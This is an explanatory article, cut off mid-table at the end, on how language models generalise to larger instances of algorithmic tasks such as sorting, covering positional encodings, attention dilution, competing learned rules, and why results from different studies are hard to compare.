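# Out-of-distribution generalisation of language models on algorithmic tasks, and the difficulty of comparing results across studies

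## What it means to test a language model outside its training distribution

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. To test whether one has learned a procedure, such as adding numbers or sorting a list, researchers commonly train it on small problems and then measure its accuracy on larger ones. The larger problems are outside the model's training distribution, the range of inputs from which its training examples came. Researchers have tested neural networks this way since at least 2014, before today's language models existed, and the tests have changed little.

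### Language models and algorithmic tasks

Language models work on tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. When a model sorts a list, the answer therefore appears one token at a time from left to right, and an early mistake stays in the text that every later token depends on. Most large models today use a neural network design called the transformer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in the example texts.

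An algorithmic task is one that a known procedure can solve correctly for inputs of any size. Sorting a list, adding two numbers and finding the shortest path through a road network are all algorithmic tasks. An instance of a task is one particular problem, such as sorting the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. The size of an instance, usually written n, is the number of digits, list elements or graph nodes it contains.

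Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, define a task more formally as a family of functions, one for each size n, all covered by a single finite description. "Check whether every bit is a 1" defines the same task for five bits and for five million. They point out that for any one fixed n, a large enough model could store a lookup table of answers instead of using the procedure. For sorting, a table for four different numbers would have to cover only 24 orders, but a table for ten would have to cover 3,628,800, and a table for twenty about 2.4 × 10^18, which no model could store.

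A test is in-distribution when its instances come from the same sizes and kinds of input as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) give a formal version in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data. They split the joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y into two factors:

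p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

A test is in-distribution if inputs occur with the same relative frequency as in the training data and each input has the same output. If either the frequencies or the outputs differ, the test is out-of-distribution. In an algorithmic task, the correct output for a given input does not change, because the sorted order of a list, for example, does not depend on where the list came from. Only the frequencies of the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift.

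### A sorting example

Suppose a researcher trains a model to sort lists of 4, 5 and 10 numbers, the training sizes that *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) used for bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort. The researcher first tests the model on new lists of the same lengths. This in-distribution test shows whether the model can do more than repeat the lists it saw in training.

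The next test uses lists of seven numbers. No training list had this length, but some were shorter and some were longer, so the test measures interpolation. A model that sorts ten numbers but fails on seven has tied what it learned to particular lengths. Success on seven rules this out but shows little else. Training on ten-number lists has already given the model practice with every position in a seven-number list and with outputs at least that long, so a method that works up to ten numbers and fails at eleven would still pass.

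Lists of 20 test extrapolation because they are twice as long as any in the training data. The model has to write a longer answer than it ever did in training and choose each next number from up to 20 candidates. Success is good evidence that the model's method does not depend on the size of the list, at least up to 20. Failure shows that whatever the model learned does not work at that size, but it does not show which part failed, and the model may still follow a sound method on lists of 10.

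*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) defines length generalisation as the ability to solve problems longer than L after training on inputs of length at most L. By that definition, only the lists of 20 test length generalisation, although the lists of 7 are also out-of-distribution in the strict sense. A convenient measure of success is the extension ratio, which is the largest size a model solves divided by the largest size in its training data. A model that solves lists of up to 20 after training on lists of up to 10 has an extension ratio of 2.

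### Why researchers test at larger sizes

Accuracy at the training sizes often does not show whether a model has learned a procedure or memorised a pattern. Testing at other sizes can help distinguish the two, because a learned procedure should work at any size, while a memorised pattern may not.

Early experiments found that networks with similar accuracy on inputs of the lengths used in training could differ widely on longer ones. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), a network with an added memory and a more conventional network, an LSTM, both learned to copy sequences of up to 20 items almost perfectly, but the LSTM clearly failed on longer sequences. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), three types of network added 20-bit binary numbers, the largest in their training data, with 100% accuracy. On 2,000-bit numbers, the Neural GPU still scored 100%, while the other two scored 0%.

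Models with the same architecture and training data can also differ in how well they generalise out of distribution. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained language models to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Models with roughly the same in-distribution error performed very differently on longer strings, though they differed only in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights.

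In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort 16 different integers, varying only the random initial weights. The networks reached 100% accuracy at that length. In the baseline setting, 26 of 100 learned a solution that uses both layers and keeps working on longer lists. The others learned a solution that breaks down on longer lists and relies on one layer's attention, the operation by which a transformer gathers information from other tokens.

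The second solution was already faulty at short lengths. It cannot sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56, but sixteen numbers picked at random almost never form such a run, so an ordinary in-distribution test would miss the problem. As lists grow, the numbers get closer together, and a list that uses every available integer is one long run. I think this is the best current evidence for testing beyond the training sizes, though it comes from very small networks on one task.

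Success at larger sizes does not prove that a model has learned the procedure. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, describe a network that multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly. It solved 2 × 2 but could fail on the same problem when each 2 was preceded by a long row of zeros. Random test instances measure accuracy on typical inputs, but a correct procedure must also handle unusual ones.

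Testing on longer inputs also has a practical motive, because long instances are rare in real data. Anil and colleagues plotted the lengths of formal proofs and worked mathematics solutions in two public collections, and the number of examples drops quickly as length grows. A model that needs examples of every length will therefore be weakest on long instances.

### Why the problems are synthetic

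Most of these experiments use a program, called a dataset generator, to produce problems of any chosen size along with their correct answers. A known algorithm computes the answers, so nobody has to label the problems by hand. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 generators, each with a program that checks answers. The user sets the difficulty, for example by choosing the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word.

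A researcher who controls the difficulty of test problems also controls how far they differ from the training data. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, argue that experimenters can use this control to find out how far a model generalises and under what circumstances, and can deliberately add awkward corner cases. Language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a fixed set of test questions, so a good score may reflect memory. With a generator, new instances are very easy to produce, and the researcher can draw a new test set for every evaluation.

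However, computed answers are not always correct. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and confirmed material defects in 13. One scoring program gave full credit to any non-empty answer. The researchers were presenting a rival collection, and they caution against reading the audit as a ranking, since they had found and fixed faults in their own tasks during development. The defects are still a reason to check a generator before trusting a score.

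### Why results do not carry across papers

Data generators are easy to write, so most research groups write their own. This does little harm within one paper, where every method is tested on the same data, but it makes methods from different papers hard to compare.

In 2022, Veličković and colleagues wrote that studies of graph neural networks, which operate on nodes and the links between them, were difficult to compare directly because they differed in the algorithms they chose, in how they presented the data and in how they trained and tested. To address this, they introduced CLRS-30, a shared generator covering thirty textbook algorithms. Two years later, *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* made the same criticism of language-model research and offered a text version of that generator. It objects that six earlier works, including that of Anil and colleagues, each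 built a dataset for that study alone, which makes it hard to judge the relative worth of their methods.

People launching a shared benchmark have an obvious interest in saying this, but Hupkes and colleagues, who were not promoting one, reached a similar view of language processing as a whole after reviewing 449 papers. They concluded that the field had no evaluation standards for generalisation and that it was unclear how the results of different studies related to each other.

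The habit continued after both complaints. In 2026 alone, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* used binary addition as its main task, while *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* used a puzzle in which coloured balls change places. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* used nested formulas, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* sorted expressions by the length of the record a program produces when it evaluates them.

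| Study | What counts as size | Training sizes | Larger test sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* | digits in each number | below 20 | 20 to 60 |
| *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* | swaps | 2 to 10 | 11 to 80 |
| *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* | levels of nesting | 1 and 2 | 3 to 30 |
| *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* | tokens in the execution record | up to 595 | above 595 |
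| Altabaa and colleagues | input size, defined per task | 8 to 32 | up to 256 |

Extension ratios, which divide the largest size tested by the largest size used in training, do not make these results comparable. The models in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* solved every test problem at nesting depth 30 after training at depths 1 and 2, a ratio of 15. The 2015 Neural GPU generalised from 20 bits to 2,000, a ratio of 100. This does not mean that the Neural GPU generalises better, because one ratio is based on levels of nesting and the other on bits, and some of the depth-30 problems were more than 41,000 tokens long. Both studies also stopped testing because of technical limits such as memory, so neither ratio marks the point at which the model fails.

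Custom datasets can be useful. Gatmiry and colleagues could analyse how their sorting networks worked because they had kept both the task and the network simple, and a broad shared benchmark would have made that harder. The complaint about custom datasets is valid when researchers claim that one method beats another but the two have never been tested on the same data.

### What the experimenter chooses

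Anyone who sets up the sorting experiment has to choose a task and a shift between training and test data. The choice of task matters because a method that helps with sorting may not help with addition. The shift is defined by which sizes go into training, which go into the test, and whether anything besides size changes between them.

Researchers also have to write the problem as text. They might separate the numbers in a list with commas or spaces, and they might have the model answer immediately or first write out a trace, which is a record of the algorithm's intermediate states.

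Researchers also choose how many models to train and how to score the answers. They may train one model or a hundred, each from a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. A list of 20 numbers with one error scores zero under exact match, which accepts an answer only if every symbol is right, but 95% under a rule that gives credit for each correct number.

Finally, whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on the model. A small transformer that starts from random weights is trained only on the lists in the experiment, so the researcher knows exactly which lengths are new to it. A large pretrained model's training data may include many sorted lists of 20 items from the internet, so a test at that length may not be out-of-distribution for it.

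## Why transformers fail on instances larger than those they were trained on

A transformer that sorts lists of 10 numbers correctly can fail on lists of 20 for several reasons, all of which involve attention. Longer lists contain positions and distances that never occurred in training. They also contain more items, which makes it harder for the model to concentrate its attention on the right one. Training may also have produced a rule that works on nearly all short lists but fails on long ones.

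### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the part of a layer in which information moves from one token to another. Each attention layer has one or more heads, which work in parallel. From every token's vector, a head computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies its query with the key of each token it can use, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives each of those tokens a score, also called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores e₁ to eₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

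weight of item k = exp(eₖ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In most language models a token can use only itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask.

Suppose a model is sorting 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and has already written 1 and 2. To find the next number, an attention head could give nearly all its weight to the 3 in the input, the smallest number above 2. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of its inputs, however many there are. Finding the largest number in a list is sharp, but taking the average is not. Sorting requires a sharp choice for each number in the output.

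### How a transformer represents order

The scores described so far depend only on what the tokens are. A head that used nothing else would give the same output if someone shuffled the earlier tokens. This is harmless for sorting them, but adding two numbers depends on each digit's place. Most transformers therefore use a positional encoding, which represents each token's position.

An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token at that position. The model can learn these vectors in training or compute them from sine and cosine functions, which are defined for every position. A relative encoding changes the attention score between two tokens according to the distance between them. T5 adds a learned number for each distance and uses the same number for all distances beyond a threshold. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance, which favours recent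 tokens.

Rotary encoding, also called RoPE, is the standard choice in large language models. It treats the entries of each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query at position n with a key at position t, only the difference between the two angles matters:

score(n, t) = qᵀ R(t − n) k

Here q and k are the query and key before rotation, and R(t − n) is the rotation for the distance between their tokens. Moving both tokens 100 places along does not change the score.

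A transformer can also work without positional encoding (NoPE). The causal mask still gives it some information about order, because later tokens can attend to more tokens. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly over t tokens gives the first one a weight of 1/t, from which later layers can compute the current token's position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a NoPE model can recover absolute positions in its first layer and use relative distances in later ones.

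They also trained models from scratch on ten tasks, most of them with instances of up to 20 items, and tested them on instances up to twice as long. Nearly all the models did well at the training lengths. On longer instances, NoPE matched or beat T5's encoding, ALiBi came in the middle, and the sine-and-cosine and rotary encodings did poorly. Other studies dispute this ranking for addition.

### Positions and distances that training did not cover

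Learned absolute encodings fail on longer sequences because training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't use. If no training sequence has more than 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 is never trained. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) showed the effect in a model with one layer and one head, trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the second-to-last token. At length 48, the version with rotary encodings was right 83% of the time, while the version with learned absolute encodings was right about 7% of the time, where guessing gives 5%. Stretching or rescaling the learned position vectors after training did not help.

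Rotary encoding has a similar but less obvious weakness. Its pairs of entries rotate at different speeds, and with the settings that Singh and colleagues used, the slowest pair takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn. Training on sequences of 8,000 tokens would cover only about a sixth of that turn. At longer distances, the pair reaches angles that did not occur in training. The score still depends only on distance, but the model has not been trained to produce sensible scores at those distances. The copying task did not expose this problem because the token to copy was always one place away.

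In larger models, the failure can be abrupt. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on sequences of 8K (about 8,000) tokens. One with ordinary attention and rotary encoding found a single planted item in 100% of tests at 8K and 0% at 16K. The researchers then applied YaRN, which rescales the rotation speeds without retraining, and the score rose to 99% at 16K but was 44% at 128K. YaRN also sharpens attention, so the recovery does not prove that unfamiliar rotation angles were the only cause of the failure.

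A longer input usually contains both new positions and new distances. To separate the two, Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept every input at 256 tokens and changed only the distance between the tokens to copy and the place where the copy began. Models trained on distances of 15 to 25 all did well within that range. Outside it, models with no positional encoding (NoPE) did best and those with rotary encoding did worst, even though every position had appeared in training. Training on a wider range of distances improved accuracy beyond the range, but accuracy grew more slowly than the range itself.

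Removing position encoding does not fully solve the problem. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter model without position encoding (NoPE) that performed better than a model with rotary encoding beyond the training length of 2,048 tokens, but still deteriorated. Hu and colleagues found a possible reason in a NoPE model that selects blocks of text to attend to. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average retrieval accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at the training length of 8K tokens, but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K. Over the same period, it became easier to read a token's absolute position from the model's internal vectors. This suggests the model was learning position patterns that held only within the training length, although the two changes could have a common cause.

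Absolute encodings can also do better than NoPE. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, the absolute encodings for later positions never appeared in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) covers the case where the encodings for all positions appear in training, for instance because short problems are placed at different points in a long text. Absolute encodings were then stronger than NoPE in both theory and experiment. A NoPE model has difficulty telling neighbouring positions apart in a long input because their signals, such as 1/999 and 1/1,000, are almost identical.

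### Randomised encodings

If unfamiliar positions cause the failure, one remedy is to use large position numbers while training on short sequences. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) drew random positions from 1 to 2,048 and sorted them. A five-item list might get positions 12, 380, 411, 1,204 and 1,990 instead of 1 to 5. These numbers preserve the order of the items but not the exact distances between them.

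The models were trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Randomising the positions raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points across 15 tasks, but the effect varied greatly. For one relative encoding, the table shows the accuracy of the best of 30 training runs, averaged over all the test lengths.

| Task | Ordinary positions | Randomised positions | Guessing |
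|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 58.3% | 95.1% | 50% |
| Bucket sort | 91.9% | 100.0% | 20% |
| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Binary multiplication | 52.2% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Parity (odd or even number of ones) | 51.8% | 52.2% | 50% |

The improvement on string reversal is strong evidence that unfamiliar positions caused most of the failure there. Parity does not depend on the order of the bits, and the model still failed on it after the positions became familiar. Something else must cause that failure, and probably the failure on binary multiplication too.

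The method also requires the researcher to choose a maximum position in advance. If the maximum is too low, long inputs exceed it, and if it is far too high, the model may see too few of the possible positions in training. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) removed the fixed maximum by drawing fractional positions between 0 and 1. At test time, they spaced the tokens evenly over the same interval, so tokens in longer inputs were closer together. On a copying task, this kept accuracy at roughly 80% at twice the training length, while a NoPE model fell to about 20% at 1.5 times the training length. Accuracy with the new method still declined as inputs grew further.

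### Attention spreads out as items are added

Even if the model had seen every position in training, a longer input would contain more items, and softmax gives each of them some weight. Veličković and colleagues proved that this limits how sharply an attention head can concentrate its weight.

Suppose all of a head's scores lie between a minimum m and a maximum M. The item with the highest score contributes at most exp(M) to the top of the softmax formula. Each of the n items contributes at least exp(m) to the bottom, so the bottom is at least n · exp(m). If d = M − m is the spread of the scores, then

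weight of any item ≤ exp(M) / (n · exp(m)) = exp(d) / n

With d fixed, every item's weight must therefore approach zero as n grows. This assumes the usual softmax temperature of 1. Softmax divides all the scores by the temperature, so a lower temperature makes attention sharper.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, as it processed a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. The average across its heads was 5.69, and exp(5.69) is about 296. If the spread were the same at other lengths, no item could get a weight above 0.30 among 1,000 items, or above 0.03 among 10,000. For a spread d and n items, an item's weight is largest when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, which gives exp(d) / (exp(d) + n − 1).

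| Items | Upper bound, exp(5.69) / n | Weight in the most favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no limit (above 1) | 0.97 |
| 20 | no limit (above 1) | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The spread varied widely between heads, from 2.28 to 14.78. For a head at the low end, the bound is about 0.01 at 1,000 items, while for one at the high end it has no effect until the input exceeds 2.6 million items. A model whose important heads have wide spreads may therefore work well at lengths where the average spread suggests it would do poorly.

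The full theorem extends this argument to every head in a transformer, provided that the vocabulary is finite, the layers are continuous, the temperature stays above zero, and each head attends to the whole input. The first two conditions together keep the scores within fixed limits however long the input becomes. The theorem does not cover a model that attends to a limited number of tokens or lowers its temperature as the input grows. It also does not give the length at which a particular model will start making mistakes, because later layers can sometimes amplify a weak signal. Eventually, however, the weight becomes too small for the computer's number format to register, and the model cannot distinguish a list with one large number from a list without it.

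Researchers trained a one-head model on sets of 5 to 16 items to find the item with the highest priority, a random number between 0 and 1, and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The items had no order, so unfamiliar positions could not affect the result. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, which is close to guessing. Attention spread out as the sets grew, but this was probably not the only cause of the decline. The average gap between the two highest priorities shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384, so the highest also becomes much harder to identify.

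In Singh and colleagues' copying experiment, the model with rotary position embeddings lost accuracy on longer sequences even though the distance to the correct token was the same at every length. Its attention peaked at the correct token in every test, but the peak became lower as the sequence grew, so other tokens diluted the result.

A common remedy is to sharpen attention by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of n. The bound then becomes exp(d · log n) / n, or n^(d − 1), which does not shrink as n grows if d is at least 1. How much sharpening a model needs is less clear. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, note that earlier proposals range from the square root of log n to its square. They show that the right amount depends on how many competing items have scores close to the highest. *Can Language Models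 Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies this spreading of attention as the cause of failures to find documents in inputs of about a million tokens, and tests length-dependent sharpening and a shortlist of documents as remedies. Veličković and colleagues also tried adjusting the temperature according to how spread out attention already was, which gave small gains on the priority task.

A transformer can fail on longer inputs because its attention falls on the wrong items, even if it stays concentrated. Hu and colleagues compared two architectures, HiLS and NSA, that attend to a limited number of text blocks and use the same positional encoding. Attention stayed almost equally concentrated in both as inputs grew from 8K to 64K tokens. At 32K, HiLS still found a single planted item in 100% of tests, while NSA found it in only 25%, down from 89% at 8K. NSA had become much less likely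 to rank a block containing the answer first.

### A rule that only works on short lists

Many rules can give the right answers on short instances, and a model trained only on those may learn one that fails on longer instances. The clearest example is sorting, where Gatmiry and colleagues found two solutions, only one of which keeps working on longer lists. Their two-layer transformers had one attention head per layer and no positional encoding, and in the main comparison they sorted numbers from 1 to 128.

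To find out which solution a network had learned for sorting lists, Gatmiry and colleagues removed its second attention layer after training. Some networks still sorted perfectly, so they had been relying on the first attention layer alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero in nearly all the others. The researchers call these solutions single-stage and two-stage. Only the two-stage networks could also sort lists longer than those they were trained on.

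Single-stage networks fail on longer lists because the numbers in them are closer together. When K numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1) / (K + 1). With N = 128, the average gap is about 7.6 for lists of 16 and about 2 for lists of 64. In most two-stage networks, the first attention layer handles the small gaps and the second handles the larger ones. The first layer also appears to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows its search.

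Attention spreads out in both kinds of network, but more in single-stage ones. The researchers counted how many numbers received a weight above 0.04 in the first attention layer. Between the training length and eight times that length, the average rose from about 1.5 to 3.1 in two-stage networks and from about 3.6 to 8.7 in single-stage ones. A poor rule can therefore make the spread of attention more harmful.

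Small changes in the scale of the random starting weights affected which solution the networks learned. In the baseline, the scale was 0.010 in both layers, and 26 of 100 networks were two-stage. Raising it to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer resulted in none.

The simpler solution sometimes works better. When the researchers trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks did better on longer inputs than two-stage networks. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. The sorting failure disappeared when each layer had two heads.

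Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found signs of a related problem in six-layer transformers, which seemed to learn a separate solution for each length. The task was to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after division by 5. The researchers counted the examples needed to train one model for each length from 2 to 10, and compared the total with the number needed for a single model that handled all of them:

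sharing factor = examples for the separate models, added together / examples for the joint model

A factor above 1 means that training at one length helps at others. When the transformers wrote out the running totals, the factor was only 0.28, so a joint model trained on all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models for each length combined. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state one token at a time, had factors well above 1 in the formats that suited them. Across the models and formats, a high factor was associated with success on longer sequences. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because a model with a separate method for each length has no method for a new one.

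### Matching the test to the failure

These failures have different causes, so the task affects which of them a test can detect. To copy a list, a model must look back about as many tokens as the list contains, so the distance grows with the list, whereas copying the previous token always requires looking back one token. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, proved that, under certain conditions, a single attention head that uses only relative positions can generalise to longer inputs when the distance is fixed but not when it grows. Their theory does not cover sorting or addition, where the right token depends on the values in the input. A positional encoding that helps with copying may therefore not help with sorting, which is one reason Altabaa and colleagues tested nine encodings on a large set of tasks.

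Whether spreading attention is a likely cause of failure also depends on the input sizes. With Gemma's average spread, going from 10 items to 20 lowers the largest possible attention weight only from 0.97 to 0.94, so a failure at 20 probably has another cause. At 10,000 items, spreading attention is a much more likely cause. The relevant count is the number of tokens a head attends to, which can be far larger than the number of list elements if the input includes separators or a long trace.

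Researchers can also test for some of these failures without lengthening the input. Nevermann and Gros changed distances within a fixed length and gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so that errors could not build up over the answer. For sorting, researchers can use a shuffled run of consecutive integers. If a network fails on such a list at its training length, the cause cannot be unfamiliar positions or a larger number of items.

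## How the choice of task decides which method looks best

In a single experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained the same set of models on every task and found that the positional encodings that work on longer inputs differ between tasks. Sine-and-cosine encodings kept working when the task was to look up the item at a given position in a list, but on a bracket-matching task, only models with no positional encoding (NoPE) did. The two tasks depend on position in different ways, so two research groups that each tested only one of them could reach conflicting conclusions and both be right.

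### The same models on seven families of task

Altabaa and colleagues wanted to compare seven theories of what transformers can do, so they looked for tasks that cover different kinds of computation and on which the theories' predictions differ.

| Family | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Boolean functions | Say whether all bits are 1, whether any bit is 1, whether at least half are (majority), or whether the number of ones is odd (parity) |
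| Indexed retrieval | Report the item at a position named in the input, or combine the bits at two or three such positions |
| Sparse functions | Combine the bits at two or three fixed positions that the input does not name, so that the model has to infer them from the training data |
| Arithmetic | Add two binary numbers |
| Dyck languages | Keep track of nested brackets, with one type of bracket (Dyck-1) or two (Dyck-2) |
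| k-hop induction | Find the previous occurrence of the current symbol, move to the symbol after it, and repeat this k times |
| Graph tasks | Say whether a graph contains a given link, or whether a path joins two nodes |

The researchers trained each network on a mix of instances of sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32, with 8,192 examples in all. They then tested it at every multiple of 16 from 48 to 256, so the largest possible extension ratio was 8. Instances of the same size differ in length between tasks. At n = 256, a Boolean instance has 256 tokens, a bracket instance 514 and a graph instance 772.

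The researchers combined three model sizes, from two layers to eight, with nine positional encodings. That gave 27 configurations, and they trained each one with five seeds, or 135 networks for each version of a task. Guessing works better on some tasks than on others, so they adjusted the scores:

normalised accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Normalised accuracy is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the highest accuracy possible from giving the same answer every time. A model had to reach a normalised accuracy of 90%. On parity, where b is 50%, this requires an accuracy of 95%. On looking up one of eight symbols, where b is 12.5%, it requires about 91%. For addition and brackets, the researchers set b to zero and counted an instance as correct only if the whole output was right.

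A task passed if at least one of its 135 networks stayed above the threshold at every size up to 256. This is a demanding standard for a single network, but a task could pass even if the other 134 failed.

### No encoding worked on every task

In the lookup task, the input ended with a token that named a position from 0 to 19, and the model had to report the symbol there. Sine-and-cosine encodings generalised to longer lists, probably because position 7 has the same encoding in a list of 20 as in a list of 200. A relative encoding would instead supply the distance from the end of the input back to position 7, which changes with the length of the list.

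Relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. Given b, d, a, c, b, the model has to find the earlier b and answer d. The answer is always one place after the matching symbol, however long the input, and a relative encoding represents that distance directly. Five of the 27 configurations solved this task up to size 256.

Only NoPE succeeded on Dyck-1 with no limit on the depth of nesting. A model can solve this task by counting the opening and closing brackets, so it does not need to know exactly where they are. But the evidence is thin, because only one seed out of five succeeded, in a medium-sized network with a marker at the start of the input. With fewer seeds, the researchers could easily have concluded that none of the encodings work.

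Kazemnejad and colleagues found that NoPE did better than sine-and-cosine encodings on their ten tasks. A study that used only the lookup task would reach a different conclusion, and neither study would be mistaken. Using a larger model does not remove the problem either, since large pretrained models that answered without reasoning failed at majority and lookup as inputs grew, although small transformers had learned both.

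The result can also depend on details that a short task description leaves out. When the researchers trained networks to detect whether a graph contains a given link, and labelled only the final answer, the networks failed. When the researchers put the question before the list of links and also labelled each link as a match or not, one configuration with a relative encoding generalised to graphs of 256 nodes. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment does not show which one helped.

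### Predicting which tasks will generalise

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for predicting which tasks a transformer can extend to longer inputs. The rule is based on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that would be hard for a transformer to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot divide a position by two.

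They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the training examples but fails on longer ones. The single-stage sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues had learned a rule that failed in this way.

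Zhou and colleagues tested four tasks for which they could write short programs and three for which they could not. Models trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect at 150 tokens. Models trained to sort lists did well on lists of 50 items when the longest training lists had at least 35. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

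Copying appeared in both groups. If every token in the text is different, the model can find the token it has just written and copy the one that followed it. Models trained on texts of up to 40 such tokens copied texts of 50 perfectly. If the text uses only two symbols, each symbol occurs many times, so the model cannot find the right place this way, and the models failed on longer texts. Two papers on "copying" could reach opposite conclusions because one used a larger alphabet.

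The conjecture is hard to apply to a new task because a researcher who fails to find a short program has not proved that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects instead that a transformer may not easily learn a short program even if one exists. A large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together, and training may not pick out the right one.

### A program that can only count

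C-RASP, which *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced, makes the idea precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program works with true-or-false values and whole numbers. It can move information between positions in only one way, by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. The following program decides whether a string of brackets is balanced:

1. At each position, let o be the number of opening brackets so far and c the number of closing brackets so far.
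2. The position is valid if o is at least c.
3. The string is valid so far if the number of invalid positions is 0.
4. The string is balanced if it is valid at the end and o = c.

The string ")(" has one bracket of each kind, but it fails at the first position because a bracket closes before any has opened. The string "(())()" passes every check. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a version for brackets nested at most four deep, which also requires that the opening brackets so far never outnumber the closing ones by more than four.

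An attention head can do this kind of counting by giving every token the same weight. Its output then contains the shares of tokens that are opening and closing brackets, which later parts of the network can compare. The comparison becomes harder as the string grows. In a string of about 500 brackets, one unclosed bracket makes the shares differ by only about 0.002.

Parity has no C-RASP program, because C-RASP can count the ones but cannot test whether the total is odd. Dyck-2 with unlimited depth has none either, because recognising it requires tracking the order in which the brackets opened. The string "([)]", for example, has the right number of each bracket but closes them in the wrong order.

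*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proved that an idealised learner finds a solution that works on longer inputs for any task with a C-RASP program. This learner picks the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantee covers NoPE and absolute encodings, with a slightly different version of C-RASP for each. Real training uses only a sample of inputs and does not always find the simplest solution.

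### How often C-RASP was right

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions with their own results on 16 tasks. They left out indexed retrieval because they had limited the positions a question could name, which made it a different task from the one the theories describe.

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Solved up to size 256? |
|---|---|---|
| All or any bits are 1 | Easy | Yes |
| Majority | Easy | Yes |
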